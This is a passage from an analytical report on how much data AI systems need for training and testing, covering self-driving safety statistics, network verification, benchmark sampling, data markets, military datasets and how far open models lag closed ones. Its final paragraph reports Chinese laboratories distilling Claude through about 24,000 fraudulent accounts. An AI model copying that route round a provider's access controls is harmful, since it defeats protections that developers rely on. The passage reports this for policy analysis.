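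On the two tracks, a real car drove among simulated ones. All figures are for estimating the crash rate to within 30%. On the 400-metre highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but cut the number of tests only 2,100-fold. The crashes had very unequal weights, so it took about 290 of them, instead of 30, to reach the same precision.

The bigger weakness is that P(x) comes from a simulator. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins is half the true rate. If nobody modelled children, a child running out from behind a parked van never appears, and no weighting can correct the omission. Feng and colleagues modelled the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road but not, for example, the weather.

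A flawed simulator does less harm when developers use it to find failures than when they use it to estimate how often failures occur. For example, they can fix a dangerous reaction to a cut-in without knowing how often cut-ins happen. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as a way to expose failures.

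### Counting evidence from before the test

Before a car's first test on public roads, its developers already have evidence from simulations, design reviews and similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results, but the usual calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". The method then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits the statement.

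Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the very low death rate it refers to, and p the human death rate, which the car has to beat. In the least favourable case, the car's rate is exactly ε with probability θ and just above p otherwise. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car beats the human rate is

θ·e^(−εn) / (θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

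n = ln(19·(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

If p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of that, a prior confidence of 90% reduces the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. A prior confidence of 10% raises it to 476 million.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it beats the human rate | Confidence after only 69 million miles |
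|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 95% |
| 50% | 273 million | 68% |
| 10% | 476 million | 19% |

The last column shows the effect of a wrong prior. If the evidence justified only 10% confidence and the developers assumed 90%, they would report 95% confidence after 69 million miles when the correct figure was 19%. Road testing could easily miss the mistake, because a car exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death. In this example, most of the case for the car's safety has to come from the earlier evidence.

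Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify the backup system by conventional methods if it doesn't rely on machine learning. However, if this statement is the only prior, no number of test miles can support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer than people.

Deaths during the test greatly increase the mileage this conservative method requires. After one death, showing that the car's rate is below about 38% of the human one takes 3.9 billion miles, even with the 90% prior. A Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand requires 1.15 billion. The conservative method requires more because the 90% prior allows for a car so safe that even one death would be very surprising.

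The same approach partly solves the problem of software updates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts test miles only for the version that drove them, but Zhao and colleagues let some of the evidence carry over. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the 90% prior applies. If the developers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original version needed.

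### Proving a property for every input

An architecture with a built-in symmetry makes some tests unnecessary. An equivariant potential predicts the same energy for a molecule in every orientation, so a test in one orientation covers them all. PET and other models that learn the symmetry from data need tests in many orientations. However, symmetry guarantees only that the predictions are consistent, so an energy that is wrong in one orientation is equally wrong in every other.

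Formal verification can prove properties that nobody built into the network. The simplest technique passes ranges of numbers through it instead of single numbers. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must give a result between 0.5 and 1.1. This one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. If the ranges at the end of the network exclude every forbidden output, the proof is complete.

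The ranges often come out too wide, because the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half and treating each half separately narrows this to −0.5 to 0.5. Verification programs repeatedly split the problem until they prove the property, find an input that violates it, or run out of time.

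An annual competition compares these programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

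Some of the problems involve networks with 13,000 parameters that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Others involve checking whether a controller with a few thousand parameters keeps a system within safe limits from every state that its safety certificate covers. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which is also the size of the largest network in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

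A proof about a controller can cover every state in the permitted range and so replace sampling. Proofs about image classifiers usually cover only small changes to one photograph, because nobody can define the set of all pictures of cats mathematically. Testers therefore still need a sample of photographs to find out how often the classifier stays right under such changes. One classifier in the 2026 competition was right on 83.5% of 10,000 test images. For 66.0% of the images, a program could prove that the classifier stayed right when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A wider version was right on 85.4%, but the program could prove this for only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%.

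The verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 entries, including the winner in one case, gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that these methods still work only on small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Developers would also have to write the property as a precise formula, which is easy for "the output stays below 5" but which nobody has done for "the model does not mislead the user".

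### A hundred questions instead of 14,000

Developers who only want to know a model's score on a large benchmark can often predict it from a few questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and university exams, gives the probability of a right answer as

1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information a question provides about θ is α²·p·(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. For the same α, a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right is about 25 times as informative as one it has a 99% chance of getting right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this formula to choose each question based on the model's earlier answers, much as active learning chooses examples to label.

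In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) applied a version of the formula with several kinds of ability to MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions. They estimated α and β for each question from the answers of earlier models, grouped similar questions and picked 100 representatives. A new model answers these 100, and the formula predicts its answers to the rest. The predicted scores differed from the scores on the full test by about two points on average.

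Careful selection needs about three quarters fewer questions than random sampling, a smaller saving than the drop from 14,000 questions to 100 suggests. For a model that is right half the time, 100 random questions would give an average error of about four percentage points, and 400 would give about two, which careful selection achieves with 100.

Selecting questions also requires results from earlier models. *Scales++* (2025) gives the total number of answers needed to score m models as km + ℓN, where k is the number of selected questions, N the size of the full benchmark and ℓ the number of answers needed beforehand for each question. If 50 earlier models must first answer all 14,000 questions, the method saves work only from the 51st new model onwards. Polo and colleagues point out that such results are freely available for many popular benchmarks.

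New models may not resemble the old ones. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) examines this problem by predicting later models' results from those of earlier models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These methods help compare models, but they can't establish that a model rarely fails. A hundred right answers and no wrong ones support only an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, and only if the questions are a random sample of real use.

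### A few human grades and many machine grades

For open-ended answers, grading often takes more effort than running the test. Another model can grade thousands of answers, but it may be too strict or too generous. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine its grades with a few human ones in a way that needs no assumptions about how good the machine grader is. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

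λ·(average machine grade on the large sample) + average of (human grade − λ·machine grade) on the small sample

With λ at 1, the first term is the machine's result and the second corrects its bias. Suppose the machine passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers that people also grade, the machine's pass rate is five points higher than the human graders'. The corrected estimate is then 75%.

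The number of human grades this saves depends on how often the two graders disagree. If they disagree on 10% of answers, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 370 human grades alone. If they disagree on 2%, with a bias of one point, it is about as precise as one from 1,600. At 20%, it is less precise than an estimate from the 200 human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by choosing λ from the data. If the machine grades are useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human grades.

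Rare failures remain a problem. If the machine overlooks a type of failure that occurs in one answer in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 human-graded answers contains it, in which case the correction won't account for it either.

### Checking a learner that had more data

A test can show that a rule has an error rate of 10%, but not whether a better rule was available. Finding that out normally takes enough data to compare all the candidate rules. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff formalised a way for a verifier to do this with less data, by questioning a learner that had much more data or could choose its own examples. The verifier doesn't have to trust the learner, because it checks the learner's claims against its own data. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes and extends this approach.

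Suppose an odd type of seal leaks at pressures between 0.3 and 0.4, holds between 0.4 and 0.5, and leaks again above 0.5. With random pressures between 0 and 1, the best single cut-off is wrong on 10% of tests. A learner can prove that no cut-off does better by pointing to the two middle ranges. Any cut-off at or below 0.4 is wrong about the seals that hold between 0.4 and 0.5, and any cut-off at or above 0.4 is wrong about those that leak between 0.3 and 0.4. The verifier can check this proof without trying every cut-off, by confirming that each of these two groups makes up about 10% of its own random tests.

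A single cut-off is easy to learn anyway, so the method is more useful for complicated rules. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Mutreja and Shafer extended the idea in 2022 to more general statistical algorithms. The protocols in the 2024 work cover certain families of yes/no functions, which are much simpler than the rules a large neural network can learn. A regulator could not yet use them to check a company's language model with a small dataset of its own.

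### When less training data also means fewer tests

Building a symmetry into a model reduces the training data it needs, but reduces the test data only for tests of the symmetry itself. To show that an equivariant potential is badly wrong on less than 0.1% of molecules, a chemist still needs to test it on about 3,000 randomly chosen molecules and find no bad errors, and rotated copies of the same molecule don't count toward that total.

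Structure that makes a network small can help more, because a complete proof may be feasible for a network with a few thousand parameters. A simple, separately verified backup system can also justify the strong prior that reduces the number of test miles needed.

Pretraining, larger ensembles and distillation do not reduce the number of tests needed, and pretraining can increase it if the model has already seen some of the test questions.

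Guarantees based on compressing a model need no test data, because they use the training data as evidence, but a small test usually gives a tighter limit on the error. For the network with a measured error of 1.02%, the guarantee limited the error only to 9.38%. If the network made no more than one error on about 50 new test images, that would support the same limit at 95% confidence.

A good simulator can replace real data in both training and testing, but using the same one for both is risky. If the simulator never includes a child behind a parked van, a self-driving car will be neither trained nor tested on that situation, so it can pass every simulated trip and still fail on the road. Testers can reduce this risk by using a simulator built from different data for the test, but they still need real-world driving to find what both simulators leave out.

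## Who holds the data that are scarce, and what they cost

Data can cost almost nothing to copy or more than $100 an hour to make. How much a developer gains from a data-efficient method depends on which kind of data it lacks: public text, work commissioned from experts, recordings of the physical world, or records that hospitals, armies and companies keep private.

### Public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the useful stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure leaves out poor text and counts good text more than once, because a model can benefit from training on it several times. By the earlier formula for repeated data, four passes over about 80 trillion unique tokens would be equivalent to training once on about 300 trillion.

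Forecasts of when developers will use up this stock have moved. In 2022, the same research institute, Epoch AI, expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Its 2024 forecast was 2026 to 2032, because filtered web pages had turned out to be a good replacement for books and repetition less harmful than feared. The concern came from a difference in growth rates. Epoch's director put the growth of online data at about 7% a year and that of training data at 200% a year, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*

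A training dataset that grew 200% a year from the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024 would reach 300 trillion by about the start of 2027. Published figures have grown more slowly. Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in 2025, some of them synthetic. Companies rarely publish these figures, and Patel's range for leading models, tens to hundreds of trillions, is too wide to show how much of the stock of text is left. The continued improvement of models through 2026 doesn't show that text is still plentiful, because much of that progress came from reinforcement learning and paid expert work.

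Most developers can get this text. The nonprofit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of web pages, and the main expense is filtering them. A developer with spare computation can also train on the same text more times or have a model reword it. The large exception is text in small languages and specialised fields, where there may be only a billion tokens.

### What a book costs

The courts will help determine whether public text stays cheap. In June 2025, two California judges found that AI companies' training on copyrighted books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, though one of them warned that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic had also downloaded pirated books, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over them. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), an overview in The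 Rio Times.

The settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Buying one copy of each at $20 would have cost about $10 million, and the judge in the case had accepted buying and scanning printed books as lawful. The settlement is therefore the cost of obtaining the books illegally, which other companies can avoid by buying them.

Licensing a book for AI training costs much more than buying a copy. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, with half going to the author. A book of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take about 7.7 million books. Licensing them at $5,000 each would cost about $38 billion. Publishers would surely accept less per book for such a large quantity, but if courts required a licence for every book, very few companies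 could afford to train on text at this scale.

On September 29, 2026, a US appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is infringement. ROSS had already shut down in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

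### Expert work made to order

The web contains many finished contracts and spreadsheets but few records of how people made them. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write worked examples and scoring rules, and to help build task environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise and a program or another model scores the result. *The data black hole at the center of AI* lists advertisements for very specific jobs, including turning old documents into polished Word files and, for lawyers, writing realistic securities filings. Patel estimates that each such skill requires at least hundreds of experts.

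Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits these experts. In November 2026, its chief executive reported more than 100 customers and gross sales of $250 million for the latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Because the company has grown so fast, its revenue over a completed period is much lower than that rate implies. Sacra, a research firm, puts it at $614 million for the first half of 2026.

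Two competitors are also large. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, earns nearly $1 billion a year from AI training at its current rate, up from $550 million. Moreau (2026) reports in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* that Surge AI had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025. The three companies' figures cover different periods, but together suggest a market of more than $5 billion a year.

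Experts receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Their pay reaches $200 an hour, according to The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* (2025), and *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* gives an average of $95. If that average still holds, customers pay about $146 an hour, and $250 million a month buys about 1.7 million hours, the work of nearly 11,000 full-time employees.

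Unlike public text, expert work is not in fixed supply, and nobody can hold all of it. Mercor provides it to competing laboratories, and a newcomer with enough money can hire the same lawyers. Automatic checks are a cheaper substitute in mathematics and programming, but no program can judge whether a merger document is good, so companies still pay lawyers to do it.

### Recordings of the physical world

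Robotics has no source of training data comparable to the web. Each demonstration normally requires a robot and an operator, and has to be recorded in real time. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks.

Companies are now paying to collect more data. Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots, has committed a billion dollars to gathering millions of real-world videos, according to *Here's A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don't Need A Billion Dollars* (Koetsier, 2026). The data business of a start-up called microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working, according to *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* (Stanciuc, 2026). If each person filmed one hour per working day,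 they would produce about 5 million hours of video a year.

Such films show what hands and objects do but not how hard the hands press or which motor commands would produce the same movement. If robots can learn as Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft, mostly from plain video and with few recorded actions, the scarce part of a robot dataset is quite small. But a game's physics is much simpler than a kitchen's, and it is still uncertain whether $32 million can replace a billion dollars of data collection.

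Companies that already have cars on the road hold most of the driving data. Waymo and Tesla collect new recordings on every trip, and a newcomer would need its own fleet or a simulator to match them.

### Records that hospitals, companies and armies keep

Medical and military records are often not for sale at any price because of privacy law or secrecy, so access depends on an agreement with the holder.

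The largest medical collections belong to organisations that already process the records. Epic, an American hospital software company, pools records of about 300 million patients, with names removed, from hospitals that use its system. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 115 billion events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, from 118 million of those patients. A single hospital cannot assemble a collection like this, but if someone shares a pretrained model, as with the brain recordings, it may need only a small labelled set from its own patients.

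Companies that hold similar confidential data can train a model together without exchanging the data. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other drug makers agreed in 2025 to fine-tune a shared model on their unpublished structures of proteins bound to drug candidates. Each company trains a copy on its own computers and shares only the changes to the parameters.

Ukraine applies a similar principle to combat data. Its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled battlefield images, mostly from the army's own DELTA system, according to The Jerusalem Post. Thousands of ordinary and infrared cameras took the images, which show tanks, artillery, infantry and drones (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Britain became the first foreign partner in August 2026. Up to 12 British companies may train models on the platform, but the data stay inside the protected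 system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*).

Ukraine asks for technology and support in return for its data. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has called the data one of the country's "cards" in negotiations, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. Under the British agreement, Ukraine gets help from universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*.

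Raw footage is much more plentiful than labelled images. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone video. At 25 frames per second, that is 45 billion frames, 9,000 times the number of images in Avengers Labs. But successive frames are nearly identical, and someone has to label the vehicles before a model can learn to tell a tank from a tractor. The data also go out of date as armies change their equipment and camouflage, so a partner needs continuing access more than a single copy.

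Other states are also opening their records to developers. Russia's defence ministry runs a platform that offers combat data to makers of unmanned systems, and more than 40 organisations have joined, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) from the state outlet Sputnik. The Pentagon has planned to let companies train copies of their models on classified records in accredited data centres while it keeps ownership of the data, as The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports. A model trained this way holds some of the secrets in its parameters, so the copy needs the same protection as the records.

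### What four kinds of developer would have to buy

A frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable general models, needs data for many different skills. Suppose the data for one skill take 300 experts 100 hours each to produce. At $146 an hour, that comes to $4.4 million per skill, or $4.4 billion for a thousand skills. The 100 hours are an assumption, but the total is close to what the three expert-data companies together earn in a year. Methods that need fewer examples per skill would save the laboratory billions of dollars, though it would probably spend the savings on more skills.

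A state with restricted records but little computing power can still train its own model for a narrow task. Five million images is only about four times the size of ImageNet, and a standard image network can train on that many within days on a single server. The state needs a partner if it wants a general model that can also read reports and plan operations, since pretraining one takes trillions of tokens from elsewhere. It can then offer the partner access to its records inside its own system, as Ukraine does.

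A scientific group that knows the symmetries of its problem needs the least data from others. It can calculate its own examples, and an equivariant model may need only a few hundred of them. The group is limited by the computing time each calculation takes, so choosing the right structures to calculate matters more than owning an archive.

The fourth developer, a small firm that adapts an open model, can start with very little data. Suppose it wants a model to draft one type of insurance report and trains it on about a thousand carefully chosen examples, as in *s1* and *LIMO*. If an expert spends two hours on each example, the set takes 2,000 hours and costs $292,000. The computation would cost far less. Fine-tuning the *s1* model took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which cost roughly $20 at $3 an hour.

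As in mathematics, this budget is enough only if pretraining has already given the open model most of the ability. The firm could also have a stronger model write the examples, as *s1* did, for a small fraction of the price.

### Whether large data holdings keep rivals out

In *Small Data's Big AI Potential*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Chahal, Toner and Rahkovsky questioned the common view that whoever has the most data will lead in AI. They described methods that work with little data and suggested that these could narrow the gap between large and small organisations. They found that research on transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task for another, was growing fastest. Transfer learning has since become the normal way to build AI systems, in the form of pretraining and fine-tuning. It helped small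 organisations but also made them dependent on the few that can afford the pretraining.

Economists have measured how much additional data is worth to a company, and their findings differ. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that a longer sales history for a product improved Amazon's forecast of its sales, but each additional week helped less, and data on more products in the same category brought little benefit. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Chiou and Tucker found little evidence that search results became less accurate after search engines shortened the time they kept users' past searches.

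Learning curves for language models also flatten. With the corrected Chinchilla values, increasing the training data from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.60, while increasing it from 1 trillion to 10 trillion lowers the loss by 0.05. At the larger scale, a competitor with a tenth of a leader's text therefore has only slightly higher average loss.

Averages can hide where a larger dataset helps. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2022) varied the data a small search engine used while keeping its algorithm the same. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and the differences in quality came from rare searches. A company with many users sees rare requests more often, so its product improves on them, which attracts more users.

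Exclusive access to government records can have a similar effect. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police contracts. Companies whose contracts gave them access to a lot of surveillance video later developed substantially more commercial software than those whose contracts gave them access to little.

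These findings are compatible if AI systems learn common cases quickly and rare ones slowly, which is also one explanation for why learning curves follow a power law. If so, a large data holding gives little protection from competitors in markets where users mostly want the common cases, such as drafting ordinary letters, but much more where customers judge a product by its worst mistakes. The gains from more data also start over with each new skill, because a thousand examples of insurance reports do little to help a system prepare tax returns. An incumbent's advantage in expert data is therefore mostly having the money to cover many skills, while a specialised competitor needs to pay for only one.

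### Companies betting on designs that need less data

Two start-ups have raised large sums to make such advantages obsolete. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 to build systems that learn more like people, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The company considers people 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. It is willing to replace even gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used in nearly all current training. Core Automation, whose founder Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026, wants to build models that need a hundredth as much data as current ones and keep learning from experience.

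In October, Flapping Airplanes raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times the January figure, but it still had no product (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The most concrete work it has described is software for Nvidia's chips that combines tasks that wait for memory with tasks that need heavy calculation, so that the chip is idle less often (UA.News, *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*). This saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of examples a model needs.

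Core Automation first raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*. It had no product in May. By August it was seeking up to $500 million more, according to a regulatory filing reported by Axios (2026). Neither company has yet supported its aim by publishing a learning curve that others could check against a well-tuned baseline. Eleven months is a short time for basic research, so this is only weak evidence about whether they will succeed.

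If Core Automation reached its goal, the $4.4 million skill would cost about $44,000, and many more organisations could afford to teach a model their own work. Existing archives would be worth less, and testing would cost as much as it does now.

### Who can afford to show that failures are rare

The small firm with the insurance model still has to find out how often the model makes a serious mistake. The table applies the rule of three and assumes that an expert takes half an hour to check each case, at the same $146 an hour.

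| Limit on the rate of serious mistakes | Cases without a failure | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $22,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $219,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $2.2 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | $22 million |

At an error limit of 0.1%, checking costs about three quarters as much as the training examples, and at 0.01% it costs more than seven times as much as the examples. Machine graders are of limited help because they can overlook rare mistakes. The firm can afford a limit of 1%, which may be enough for drafts that a person reviews anyway. It probably can't afford the stricter limit needed for a system that approves claims or doses of medicine on its own.

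Data for physical systems cost even more. Driving 275 million miles at 25 miles per hour takes 11 million hours. At $25 an hour, safety drivers' wages alone would come to $275 million. Waymo has covered most of that cost by carrying paying passengers, which required a rich parent company and many years of earlier testing.

Armies have no comparable way to collect ordinary miles. Agon, a London company, raised $70 million in November 2026 to test drones and other military robots in virtual environments (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK defence startup Agon raises $70M to simulate the battlefield*). Testers need real recordings to check whether the virtual battlefield is accurate, so a state with combat data has an advantage in testing as well as in training. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that systems trained on its data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time, but its published figures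 don't show how often the same systems mark a civilian car as a target. To measure that, someone has to check a large sample of what the systems marked.

A laboratory can also spread the cost of testing over far more users than a small firm can. Each adapted version of an open model is a new system that needs its own tests. If a hundred insurers each adapted an open model and tested it to a limit of 0.01%, they would spend about $220 million in total. One supplier serving all of them with a single model would spend $2.2 million, as long as its test cases fairly represented the work at every insurer.

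## How fast others can follow, and what controls on data can achieve

A laboratory that pays experts to teach its model many skills has to sell access to the model to earn the money back, and competitors can then train on the model's answers. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this to explain why open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Patel thinks rivals would take longer to catch up if progress came mainly from training settings and small architecture changes, which a model's answers don't reveal.

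### Whether progress comes from data or from algorithms

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still ranks computation as perhaps the most important resource for research. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency gains cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a sixth each year.

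An estimate like this can't settle the disagreement, because it compares models' scores only with the computation used to train them. Anything else that raises a score counts as algorithmic progress, including cleaner text and better worked examples. A filter for web pages is an algorithm, but it raises scores only by improving the data.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify. Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of these losses and the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

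| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement came after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* draws the same conclusion about OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 and adds that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

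Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making data, because the model trains on its own successful attempts. Calling it a new algorithm would be equally accurate. The distinction matters mainly to followers, who can copy the solutions without the method the leader needed to produce them.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed how much a follower can get this way by training smaller Qwen models on text written by its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results on two mathematics tests and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

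| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's text | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's text | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's text | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of training, according to Epoch AI. That is good evidence for Patel's claim that a model's outputs contain much of what it has learned, at least in mathematics.

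How quickly rivals catch up is weaker evidence, because methods spread quickly too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Rivals can also buy the data. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments, and that sellers often offer the same ones more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. We should therefore expect a short lag under either account.

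### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, measures the lag differently, by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his results up to December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

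Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate result for cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

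| What the estimate compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Raschka's general index, at release | about 2–6 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that some open models score higher partly because their training targeted well-known tests. The lag is also longer for anyone who wants to run a model on their own computers. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. On the hardware chart in Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points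 below.

All of these figures date closed models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead over China, though this is a personal estimate. By public release dates, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

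The lag has shrunk unevenly. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024 but had almost no lead in February 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 came out. Closed reasoning models then widened the gap to 3.3 points. Four months is thus an average over a short period, and the next new method could lengthen the lag.

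### Training on a competitor's answers

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, and some let customers distil those models too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, in which a developer copies another model's abilities without permission. According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, also cites published statements about distillation from OpenAI and Google.

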